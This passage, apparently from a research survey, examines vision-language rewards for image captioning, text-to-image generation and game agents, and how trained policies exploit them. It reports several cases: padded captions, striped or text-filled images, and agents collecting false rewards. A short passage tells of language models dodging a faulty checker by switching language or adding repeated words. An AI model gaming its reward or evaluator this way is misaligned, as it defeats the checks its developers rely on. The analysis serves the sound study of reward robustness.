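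PAC-S++ has a higher static correlation with human ratings than PAC-S, an earlier version that fine-tunes only CLIP's last layers, but using it as the reward did not clearly improve the trained policy. The correlation rose from 53.9 to 54.5 on Flickr8k-Expert and from 55.7 to 58.3 on Composite, another set of human ratings. After training with ViT-B/32 features, the policy's CIDEr was 40.7 with PAC-S and 36.3 with PAC-S++. With features from a larger CLIP model, it was 51.1 with PAC-S and 51.8 with PAC-S++. The PAC-S results come from another paper by much of the same group, so small differences may be due to the training runs.

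### Negatives from earlier policies

For Self-Cap, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) used the mistakes of earlier policies to repair the reward, in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*. The method has four steps:

1. Train one captioner on CLIP-S and another on PAC-S, both with references.
2. Have both write a caption for every training image.
3. Fine-tune CLIP on COCO, with these captions as wrong answers.
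4. Train a new captioner on the resulting reward, without references.

The loss in the third step works like NegCLIP's, except that each image has two extra wrong captions instead of one. These captions are useful negatives because the policies wrote them to earn a high score. In the earlier example with two captions, the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.31 if the wrong caption scores 0.01 above the correct one instead of 0.01 below it. Training therefore changes the reward most where the old reward preferred the policy's caption to the human one.

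With ViT-B/32 features, the new policy reached a CIDEr of 81.4 and repeated 2.6 words per caption. To find out which negatives mattered, Moratelli and colleagues also made some by hand. To imitate the usual failures of CLIP-trained captioners, they repeated or removed random words in human captions, swapped two words, or replaced a word with a random one.

| Negatives used to repair the reward | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
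| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made | 41.2 | 19.7 | 27.4 |
| From the CLIP-S policy | 57.3 | 21.6 | 27.5 |
| From the PAC-S policy | 78.9 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| From both policies | 81.4 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Hand-made and from the PAC-S policy | 70.0 | 21.3 | 27.1 |
| Hand-made and from both policies | 60.4 | 21.0 | 27.3 |

The hand-made negatives may have contributed nothing. PAC-S fine-tunes CLIP on COCO without such negatives, and it reached almost the same CIDEr (40.7). The negatives are short human captions with a word missing or out of place, whereas a CLIP-trained policy typically writes a good description and then adds phrases such as "in the background of a home area setting". A reward can therefore learn to reject the negatives without learning to reject those phrases.

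Adding hand-made negatives made good results worse, which is harder to explain. The paper gives no reason, but one possible cause is that some of the damaged captions are still correct. Removing "small" from "a small black dog" leaves a correct, shorter caption, which training then treats as wrong. This trains the reward to penalize leaving words out, while the policy-made negatives train it to penalize superfluous words. If the first effect partly cancels the second, the new policy writes longer captions.

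The other two columns fit this explanation. BLEU-4 measures how many of the caption's phrases also appear in the references, so extra words lower it. METEOR depends mainly on how many of the references' words appear in the caption. Adding hand-made negatives to those from both policies lowered BLEU-4 from 23.6 to 21.0 and left METEOR at 27.3, as we would expect if the captions kept the same relevant words and added others. Measuring caption length and repeated words for each row would test this directly.

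Hand-made negatives can also work. The grammar repair of 2022 also trained on damaged captions, and it reached a CIDEr of 71.0 with features from a smaller CLIP model, RN50. Self-Cap reached 72.0 with RN50 features and repeated slightly more words. The captioners and training schedules differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that how a repair uses the negatives matters as well as where they come from. The grammar repair used them to train a separate score with a limited range, whereas Self-Cap's hand-made variant used them to change the image-text similarity itself.

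### Whether a new policy finds new exploits

Self-Cap learned from the exploits of two earlier policies, and the policy trained with it could then find others. The sample captions show no obvious new exploit, but some of the old one remains, since the policy repeats 2.6 words per caption, compared with 1.5 before reinforcement learning. Moratelli and colleagues did only one round of repair. A second round would use the Self-Cap policy's captions as negatives, repair the reward again and train another policy. If repeated words and human ratings then stayed about the same, the repair would have withstood a new search for exploits.

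More rounds could also do harm. The policies that supplied Self-Cap's negatives used references in their rewards, so their captions were probably not very bad. In Sarto and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on CLIP-S with references had a CIDEr of 92.5, higher than that of human captions, and repeated only 2.6 words. Many of the negatives may therefore describe their images correctly. Training against them teaches the reward to distinguish the policy's style from that of COCO's annotators, and as the policy improves, style accounts for more of the difference between their captions.

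This also complicates the CIDEr result, because a reward that gives higher scores to COCO-style captions raises CIDEr on COCO whether or not the descriptions improve. Results on other datasets suggest that style isn't the whole explanation. On nocaps, which includes kinds of objects that COCO lacks, CIDEr was 9.8 for plain CLIP-S, 35.7 for PAC-S and 46.3 for Self-Cap. On VizWiz, a set of photos taken by visually impaired people, it was 1.3, 20.1 and 27.0, respectively. The rewards ranked in the same order as on COCO, but Self-Cap's lead over PAC-S was much smaller.

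### Limiting the policy instead of repairing the reward

A captioner can also get good results from the plain CLIP score if training keeps it close to where it started. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) showed this with DiCO, a training method they describe in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*. They start from an objective that subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the imitation-trained captioner $\pi_0$. The best policy for this objective is

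$$\pi(c \mid I) \propto \pi_0(c \mid I)\, e^{R(I,c)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward were CLIP-S itself and β were 0.2, the value they use. Broken captions average about 0.85 and ordinary ones about 0.755, so the exponential would make a broken caption only about 1.6 times as likely, relative to an ordinary one, as it was under the original captioner. The original captioner almost never writes a long string of repeated words, so such captions would remain very rare.

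DiCO doesn't apply this formula directly. For each image, the captioner writes five captions and CLIP picks the best one. Training then makes that caption more likely relative to the other four, measured against the original captioner's probabilities. These are the CIDEr scores with ViT-B/32 features:

| Reward | Self-critical training | DiCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain CLIP-S | 1.1 | 81.7 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 84.8 |

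DiCO with the unrepaired reward does as well as self-critical training with Self-Cap's repaired reward (81.7 against 81.4). Retrieval R@1 is also similar, at 46.3% for DiCO and 47.1% for Self-Cap. DiCO's result does depend partly on the references, because the researchers used a reference-based score to decide when to stop training.

The apparent value of a repair depends on the training method. Replacing CLIP-S with PAC-S adds about 40 points of CIDEr under self-critical training but only 3 under DiCO, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its base policy. This fits the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the possible harm from an imperfect proxy grows with that distance. To find out how robust a repaired reward is, researchers need to test it without the penalty or at several strengths. For someone who only wants better captions, adding the penalty may be easier than repairing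 the reward.

### Results since 2024

More recently, *L-CLIPScore* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also found that a score can do well on static benchmarks but fail as a training reward. The paper compressed CLIP to about a third of its size and trained the smaller model to score matching image-caption pairs at least as high as CLIP does and mismatched pairs no higher. The smaller model correlated slightly better than CLIP with the Flickr8k-Expert ratings (51.6 vs. 51.2) and was more accurate on FOIL (90.1% vs. 88.7%). But a captioner trained on this score alone wrote strings of repeated words and had a CIDEr of 47.2, compared with 114.5 for a captioner trained on CIDEr.

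Li and colleagues solved this by giving equal weight to CIDEr and a version of their score that also uses references, which brought CIDEr to 118.7. However, the mixture raised the image-text score only to 77.7, compared with 76.3 after training on CIDEr and 82.3 after training on the new score alone. The 2022 mixture of CIDEr and CLIP-S similarly reached an R@1 of only 24.4%, compared with 42.5% for CLIP-S alone. In both cases the references prevented the breakdown, but the captions gained little of the extra detail that had made CLIP attractive as a reward.

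Some newer work replaces the similarity score with question answering. In *CapRL* (2025), a language model that can't see the image answers multiple-choice questions about it using only the caption, and the captioner's reward is the accuracy of the answers. The paper chose this design partly to avoid reward hacking, since using a model as a judge can encourage captions that are too long or too short. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video and adds a reward for length.

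Reinforcement learning for captioning still has problems with these newer rewards. *CCCaption* (2026) reports overly long descriptions and severe hallucinations, while *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tries to prevent the opposite failure, where a captioner leaves things out to avoid mistakes. According to *Re$^3$Cap* (2026), captioners trained with reinforcement learning still lag behind those trained on example captions.

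Questions could make the reward depend on whether a caption gets relations right, which a grammar score can't do. If one question is which cube is on top, a caption that reverses the cubes leads to a wrong answer and lowers the reward. But a captioner can still get a relation wrong without lowering its reward if no question covers it.

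## Contrasting prompts in text-to-image training and visual control

Hard negatives can also repair a reward without changing the model's weights. The designer lists some wrong descriptions alongside the goal, and a scene gets a high reward only if it matches the goal better than the wrong descriptions. Researchers have used this method to train image generators and agents that move through a simulated home or operate a phone.

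### Scoring the goal against alternatives

Let $r(s,l)$ be the model's ordinary score for scene $s$ and description $l$. With the goal $l_0$ and wrong alternatives $l_1,\dots,l_m$, the normalized reward is the softmax

$$R(s) = \frac{e^{r(s,l_0)/\tau}}{e^{r(s,l_0)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(s,l_j)/\tau}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and a smaller temperature τ makes it more sensitive to small gaps. The first two rows below use the invented cube scores from the first section, and the other two are new. The reversed sentence is the only alternative, and τ is 0.01.

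| Scene | "A red cube on a blue cube" (goal) | "A blue cube on a red cube" | Normalized reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red on blue | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Blue on red | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Red held in front of blue | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Red hides blue from the camera | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

The wrong stack scores higher than the right one on the goal, but it scores even higher on the alternative, so its reward drops to 0.27. In the notation of the section on hard-negative training, the gap between the two captions' scores is $2(b+d)$ for the right stack and $2(b-d)$ for the wrong one. The preference $a$ for one scene cancels out, which doesn't happen in hard-negative training. The right stack therefore gets the higher reward whenever $d$ is positive. This works only if CLIP's scores contain some information about the right pairing, and its near-chance results on colour-swapped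 captions suggest that they often contain very little.

The last two scenes fail the task but get a higher reward than the correct stack. In the third scene, the arm holds the red cube in front of the blue one, which no listed description covers. Adding "a red cube in front of a blue cube" would cut the reward to 0.12 if CLIP scored that sentence at 0.35. But someone has to think of the description before training, and the policy may then learn another failure that isn't on the list.

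Normalization introduces the error on the fourth scene. Plain CLIP gives the scene only 0.22, but the softmax depends only on gaps between scores for the same picture, so a poor match to both sentences does not by itself lower the reward. Adding "a red cube" to the list would lower this scene's reward, but it would also lower the reward for the right stack, since that description is true of it too.

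### Alternatives written by a language model

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, apply this softmax to image generation and call it TextNorm. They assign each prompt to one or more of eight categories, such as counting, colours or spatial relations. They show GPT-4 examples of how image generators typically fail in those categories and ask it for alternative captions. For "Four cars on the street", their example alternatives have two, three, five and six cars. They want alternatives that differ only slightly from the prompt, because very different captions would score low and add almost nothing to the sum.

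However, some of their example alternatives are also accurate descriptions. One alternative to "Greek statue of a man tripping over a cat" is "Greek statue of a man", which is true of any correct picture. The softmax then lowers a correct picture's reward because it also matches this alternative, much as hard-negative training can penalize correct paraphrases.

The paper lists real scores for two pictures generated for the prompt "a deer and an orange". The first apparently shows both and the second only a deer. BLIP-2 is another image-text model, and PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated images. The bottom row applies the softmax with τ = 0.01, a value chosen here for illustration.

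| Description | BLIP-2, picture 1 | BLIP-2, picture 2 | PickScore, picture 1 | PickScore, picture 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A deer and an orange (goal) | 0.407 | 0.411 | 0.232 | 0.228 |
| A deer | 0.347 | 0.432 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
| A deer and two oranges | 0.391 | 0.388 | 0.236 | 0.222 |
| A deer-like orange | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.221 | 0.222 |
| An orange-like deer | 0.391 | 0.394 | 0.222 | 0.224 |
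| Normalized reward | 0.596 | 0.106 | 0.305 | 0.311 |

Normalization corrects BLIP-2, which had preferred the picture without the orange. It makes PickScore slightly worse, because PickScore wrongly rates two oranges as the best match for the first picture. So the repair depends on the model scoring both the goal and the alternatives correctly.

### TextNorm on labelled images

Kim and colleagues built the TIA2 benchmark from 550 prompts, with 50 images per prompt generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority label was "good" for 42% of the images. The measure below, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen good image outscores a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike most of the retrieval benchmarks, this test fixes the text and varies the image, as a robot's reward does.

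| Reward | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

TextNorm here combines the normalized scores of PickScore and ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences. For two-object prompts, it averages the two scores. For other prompts, it also subtracts a penalty when the scores differ.

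Contrasting prompts may account for only a small part of the improvement. Averaged over all prompts, plain PickScore reached 0.764, and adding GPT-4's contrasting prompts raised this to 0.780. Adding the second model raised it to 0.822. With random prompts in place of GPT-4's, the score fell to 0.641, well below plain PickScore. The researchers also tuned TextNorm's temperature and disagreement penalty on this benchmark, which may inflate its scores slightly.

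The test provides little evidence about word order. The two-object prompts have the form "a deer and a truck", where swapping the nouns doesn't change the meaning. Only ten of the 550 prompts belong to the benchmark's spatial category, and people judged 14% of the images for those prompts correct.

### Optimizing against the plain and normalized rewards

Kim and colleagues then applied three kinds of optimization pressure. In the lightest, they generated 16, 64 or 256 images and kept those with the highest reward. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated 100 images per prompt and trained the generator on the ten with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning, they repeatedly generated new images and used the images' rewards to update the generator.

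With BLIP-2 as the reward, the selected images got worse as the number of candidates grew, so even choosing among 256 images was enough to exploit it. Human raters compared images chosen by TextNorm with those chosen by ImageReward or PickScore, and they judged the TextNorm images the better match to the prompt two to three times as often as the worse match.

Three people compared 60 sets of four images for the two kinds of training. After supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on matching the prompt, and its image quality was similar or slightly better. After reinforcement learning, its lead on matching the prompt was larger, but its image quality was worse.

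Whether this is reward hacking depends on the true reward. If only the match to the prompt counts, the repair held up under the strongest search of the three. If image quality also counts, the policy got worse at something the reward didn't measure. The researchers suspect that quality fell because TextNorm's settings came from the labels of annotators who had judged mainly whether the images matched the prompts.

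The experiment provides limited evidence about contrasting prompts for two reasons. First, the human comparisons tested TextNorm's two-model reward against single models, not against the same two models without normalization. Given the static results, the second model could account for much of the advantage. Second, the researchers used each reward to choose its own checkpoint, the earliest one at which the most images outscored the original generator's. A better reward therefore helped both in training and in deciding when to stop, and the comparison doesn't show what longer training would have done.

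### Negative prompts in a simulated home and on a phone

Baumli and colleagues use the same softmax for control, with other goals from the agent's task set as the alternatives. They pick these at random once and keep them fixed throughout training. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the softmax exceeds a threshold β. The episode then ends, so the agent can't collect the same false reward repeatedly.

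A threshold makes rewards rarer but doesn't prevent rewards for unlisted failures. With one alternative, the goal's score must exceed the alternative's by more than $\tau \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$, or 0.022 for τ = 0.01 and β = 0.9. In the cube table, the right stack has a margin of 0.01 and gets no reward, while the last two scenes have margins of 0.04 and 0.03 and both count as successes.

Playhouse, one of their two environments, is a simulated home seen through the agent's eyes, where the agent has to find an object, lift it, or place it near another one. In AndroidEnv, the agent opens apps on an emulated phone by touching and swiping, with either ten common apps or those ten plus fifty less familiar ones. Using other goals as alternatives suits the phone better than the home, because opening the wrong app is an obvious mistake and the other apps are already listed. In the home, the names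 of other objects don't help distinguish touching an object from lifting it.

In every task family, the true return rose with the VLM reward during training but stayed systematically lower. Baumli and colleagues attribute this gap to errors in the VLM reward. But they measured the VLM reward on the training goals and the true return on held-out goals, so poorer performance on new goals could explain part of the gap.

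They also compared CLIP models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of Playhouse trajectories. Larger models had better combinations of precision (the share of rewards that were deserved) and recall (the share of successes that earned a reward). Agents trained with the more accurate models also had higher true returns, so the static test predicted which rewards would train better policies in this case. All of these rewards used the softmax and threshold, so the comparison tests the effect of model size, not the repair. In the Android tasks, more descriptive prompt templates such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" produced better agents than commands such as "Open [TASK]".

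### Training image generators on compositional rewards

A yes-or-no question avoids the need for a list, since "no" covers every failure, but the VLM still has to notice the failure. VQAScore is the probability that a VLM answers "Yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it as a training reward. In *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024), picking the best of three to nine images by VQAScore improved human ratings two to three times as much as picking by PickScore or ImageReward. Choosing from so few images applies very light optimization pressure.

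Another approach checks the parts of a prompt separately. GenEval, a widely used benchmark, uses an object detector to find and count objects, computes their relative positions from the boxes around them, and uses CLIP only to name each object's colour. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on rewards from this kind of check, with and without a penalty for departing from the original generator.

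| Generator | GenEval | Image quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

The two trained generators reach the same training reward, but one produces much worse images. As with the captioners, the result depends on how far the policy can move during training. The penalty also slowed training, so reaching this reward took longer.

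Much of the gain on composition seems real. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99 on positions and from 0.52 to 0.86 on matching attributes to objects. On a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545. Unlike CLIP, a reward that computes "left of" from bounding boxes is sensitive to word order, but a designer has to program each relation.

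*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments on images from eight generators and found that GenEval increasingly marks correct images as wrong. GenEval gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model, a score of 44.8%, close to the human score of 42.5%, but it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4% where people gave 93.1%. GenEval's object detector learned from COCO photos, in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them, and it can miss a table drawn differently. *EPIC* (2026), an image-generation paper unrelated to the reward distance of the same name, similarly reports that GPT-5.5 checked 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 correct.

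A generator can therefore raise its GenEval score by drawing objects the way the detector expects, without composing scenes any better. For two generators closely related to the one Liu and colleagues trained, GenEval scores were 5.4 and 7.4 points below human scores, so this probably explains only a small part of a 32-point rise. False positives could explain more, but the human study didn't include a generator trained on this reward.

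*GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes more severe failures. Under one training method, the images developed horizontal and vertical stripes. Generators rewarded for legible writing filled more and more of the picture with text, until the rest of the scene no longer mattered. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on the newer GenEval 2. One generator scored 84.5 on GenEval 2 after training on a single reward and 46.8 after training on several rewards together, but the single-reward version did worse on all six other scores in the comparison.

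### Static accuracy and behaviour under training

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewards detect malformed objects and trained generators on three of those rewards. The static test used 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, only one of which had visible defects. The last two columns show how realistic GPT-4o judged images from a small and a larger version of the generator Janus-Pro after training.

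| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Realism, small | Realism, larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | – | – | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| VLM fine-tuned on prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Human-preference model (HPS) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

None of the three rewards reliably scored the clean image higher in the static test, and the generators trained on each reward all produced defects such as duplicated limbs or a person's body merged with a bear's head. But the test couldn't predict which rewards would lead to more realistic images. Training on the detector or the fine-tuned VLM lowered several automatic quality scores, but GPT-4o's realism rating rose under every reward for the small generator, though it fell under two of the three for the larger one. How much reward hacking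 the researchers find therefore depends on the judge and on how good the generator was before training.

They also repaired the rewards by asking a VLM whether an image contains unrealistic defects and adding its answer to the reward. An automatic search rewrote the question using about 200 labelled images. The new score was higher for the clean image in 161 pairs. In this case the gain on the static test carried over to training, where adding the score to the detector reward raised realism to 0.56 for the small generator and 0.63 for the larger one, and slightly improved how well the images matched their prompts.

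*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared static accuracy with results after training for five sizes of reward model. The reward is the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether a new image is better than a reference image for the same prompt, so it contrasts images instead of descriptions. People judged how well images from two trained generators matched their prompts.

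| Reward model parameters | Accuracy on similar data (%) | Accuracy on other datasets (%) | Human score, FLUX.1-dev | Human score, Seedream 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward training | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

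Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on other datasets is the better predictor. That holds for Seedream, but for FLUX.1-dev, accuracy on similar data gives the correct order, including the 2-billion-parameter model ahead of the 4-billion one. Parameter count alone also gives the correct order for Seedream, so five models are too few to show which static test is better.

They also argue that large reward models resist hacking, on the evidence that the rewards stay more varied late in training. Low variation can mean that the generator draws nearly the same high-scoring image every time, but rewards would also vary little if it did every prompt well, so the human scores are stronger evidence.

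A reward model's size or accuracy on fixed data doesn't guarantee that it will work well in reinforcement learning. In image editing, *EditScore* (2025) found that training was unstable with an unmodified 72-billion-parameter VLM as the reward model but worked with a specialized 7-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies text, found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed data, but judges that answered directly usually trained better policies.

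## Fine-tuned CLIP rewards for instruction-following agents in games

Huang and colleagues tested task fine-tuning of CLIP in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, a study that also appeared as *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024). They looked for compositional errors in the fine-tuned models and then trained agents on the models' scores. (The driving studies in the section on baseline projection are by a different Huang.)

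### Three games and two reward models

The researchers chose games that rarely give a reward of their own. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with keys and locked doors, the agent follows 97 instructions the researchers wrote by hand. In the Minigrid task, it has to touch at least three objects in the right order in a nine-room maze, and only the complete sequence earns a reward. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, the agent follows a fixed list of instructions that leads to mining a diamond.

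The agent receives a VLM score for the current instruction in addition to the game's own reward. One reward model, Pixl2R, uses CLIP to score only the latest frame. The other, ELLM-, scores a short sequence of frames with either X-CLIP, a similar model trained on videos, or CLIP with an added network for sequences. ELLM- is a variant of ELLM, from *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), that uses the fixed instructions instead of goals suggested by a language model during play.

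The fine-tuning data for Crafter and Minigrid were about 80,000 clips of expert play, with instructions generated from the games' internal data. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers labelled about 300 examples by hand.

Both reward models switch to the next instruction once the agent's total reward for the current one reaches 2.0. An agent that scores 0.2 in every frame reaches that total after ten steps, whether or not it has completed the instruction. Huang and colleagues took this rule from earlier work and acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee completion.

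On a static test, both fine-tuned CLIP reward models looked accurate in Crafter, with 98% precision. Their precision was 83% and 88% in Montezuma's Revenge, and 70% and 73% in Minigrid. X-CLIP's precision was far lower in Crafter (21%) and Minigrid (17%).

However, these figures are inconsistent with others in the same table. For Pixl2R in Crafter, the table lists 98% for both precision and recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it should also be 98%, but the table lists 76%. If the recall and F1 score are right, the precision was only about 62%.

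Even a true precision of 98% could be misleading. Suppose half the test pairs were correct, and the model accepted 97% of the correct pairs and 1.5% of the wrong ones. Its precision would be about 98.5%. If only one moment in 1,000 completes an instruction during training, the same model's precision drops to about 6%, even before the policy has learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Reversed, negated, swapped and truncated pairs

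Huang and colleagues looked for compositional errors by altering correctly matched pairs of clips and instructions. They played the clip backwards or negated the instruction by adding "do not" to the start. They also joined two pairs into one longer pair, then swapped the order of either the clips or the instructions. In other joined pairs, they shortened either the clip or the instruction, so that a clip might show only the first of two steps.

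The fine-tuned models correctly gave low scores to ordinary mismatched pairs, but they gave high scores to the altered pairs in all three games, especially pairs with negated instructions. The paper plots these scores without listing the values.

A likely reason is that the fine-tuning, like CLIP's original training, gave the models little need to notice order or negation.

These tests don't show how much a policy could gain from each error. The joined pairs, for example, don't occur during training, because the reward model scores one instruction at a time and moves through the list in order. Reversal is more relevant. A single frame of an agent halfway up a ladder looks the same whether it is climbing up or down, so fine-tuning can't teach Pixl2R to tell the two apart.

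The researchers also describe confusion between "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which resembles the error with the two cubes. But none of their alterations swaps an attribute or an object, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning fixed this kind of error.

### What the trained agents did

All the agents below used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The comparison agent, DEIR, ignores the instructions and gets a bonus for reaching observations it hasn't seen before. The score is a geometric average of the agent's success rates on the individual instructions. Its scale differs between games, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

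| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.151 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| Novelty bonus (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.6 | 19.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 31.0 | 11.9 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents with either VLM reward did worse than agents with no added reward. The drop was clearest in Minigrid, where adding Pixl2R to the novelty bonus cut the score from 55.6 to 17.4. In Montezuma's Revenge, the VLM rewards made little difference.

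The Crafter result is weaker evidence against the reward models, because the problem lay partly in the instructions. A fixed list doesn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks, and Huang and colleagues found that following it limited the agent's performance. Even a reward model that judged every instruction perfectly might have lowered the score.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents collected rewards over large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs, and tended to settle for the easiest rewarded actions. In the other two games, the researchers measured how many steps each reward came before or after the actual completion. Some rewards came too early, and some completions went unrewarded. Unrewarded completions were common in Minigrid, whose abstract shapes look very different from the photos CLIP learned from.

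Huang and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their maps show where the agents collected rewards, but not whether the VLM reward kept rising during training while true success stalled. Some of these agents may instead have learned little from a noisy signal.

### False positives against false negatives

To separate the effects of missing and false rewards, Huang and colleagues replaced the VLM with a program that reads the agent's position from the game. One version left out the reward for x% of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The agents' final score fell more with the false rewards than with the missing ones.

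However, the same x produces different amounts of error for false negatives and false positives. On a map with 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals worth 1 each, x = 10 removes one subgoal reward, a loss of 1. It also adds 100 false rewards worth 10 in total, as much as all the real subgoals together. The comparison is therefore tougher on false positives, even though the percentages match.

A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, which the agent had to leave through a particular door. RND is another novelty bonus. Learning speed is the number of successes per training episode, averaged over five runs.

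| Reward | Learning speed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added reward | 0 | 0% |
| RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND and instruction reward with false positives | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND and instruction reward that ignores order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The version with false positives gave a small reward whenever the agent came within a certain distance of a target. The last version detected every subtask correctly but rewarded later subtasks before the agent had done the earlier ones. Agents often tried to follow the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key. Completing all the subtasks would still have earned the highest total reward, but most agents never did so.

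This is the study's best evidence that a compositional error can ruin a policy, because the reward model's only fault was ignoring order. However, the fault was simulated, so the result doesn't show how often a fine-tuned CLIP model makes this error.

Huang and colleagues treat RND alone, a novelty bonus, as the case where every instruction reward is missing. RND alone beats both faulty versions of the instruction reward, so they conclude that false negatives do less harm than false positives. But that conclusion depends on RND. Without it, agents with no instruction reward had no other reason to explore and never succeeded, while agents with the perfect reward always did.

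*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language-model training. One automatic checker marked correct answers as wrong whenever they were in English. This delayed learning but didn't stop it, because one model switched to Chinese and another added repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. When a checker rejects every answer in some subject area, the model has nothing to learn from there and can't improve. The damage from false negatives thus depends on whether the policy can still find some behaviour that earns a reward.

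Both failures also occur in robot experiments. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that general-purpose VLMs mostly led to reward hacking. Its own reward model recognized failures more often, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from.

### Why overestimating a state may hurt more

Huang and colleagues also make a theoretical argument for the asymmetry. They treat the VLM reward as a heuristic $h(s)$, an estimate of $V^*(s)$, the best true return the agent can get from state $s$. They then use a theorem from *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which splits a policy's total loss into two parts. One part is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the altered reward. The other, called the bias, comes from training on the altered reward in the first place, and it is at most

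$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

The first sum adds up underestimates along the path of the best policy $\pi^*$. The second adds up overestimates along the path of the trained policy $\pi$, compared with $\tilde V^*$, the best return under the altered reward. The number β lies between 0 and 1, and a lower β means more reliance on the heuristic.

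The states in the first sum stay the same during training, but the trained policy determines the states in the second. Once the policy finds an overestimated state, it tends to go there more often and may find others nearby, so the errors can accumulate. The second sum also discounts later errors less. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a constant error at every step adds up to about twice its size in the first sum and 100 times in the second.

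A heuristic is pessimistic if, in every state $s$, some action leads to an expected reward plus discounted heuristic value of at least $h(s)$. When this condition holds, the second sum can't be positive and only underestimates contribute to the limit, but one false positive can break it.

The argument compares two upper limits on loss, and a higher limit doesn't prove that the actual loss is higher. It also assumes that the instructions describe a nearly optimal route and that the VLM reward falls as the agent departs from it. The paper's own experiment contradicts the first assumption. The RND agent learned to jump straight to a rope, a shorter route than the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions. This shortcut helps explain why it learned faster than the agent with the perfect instruction reward.

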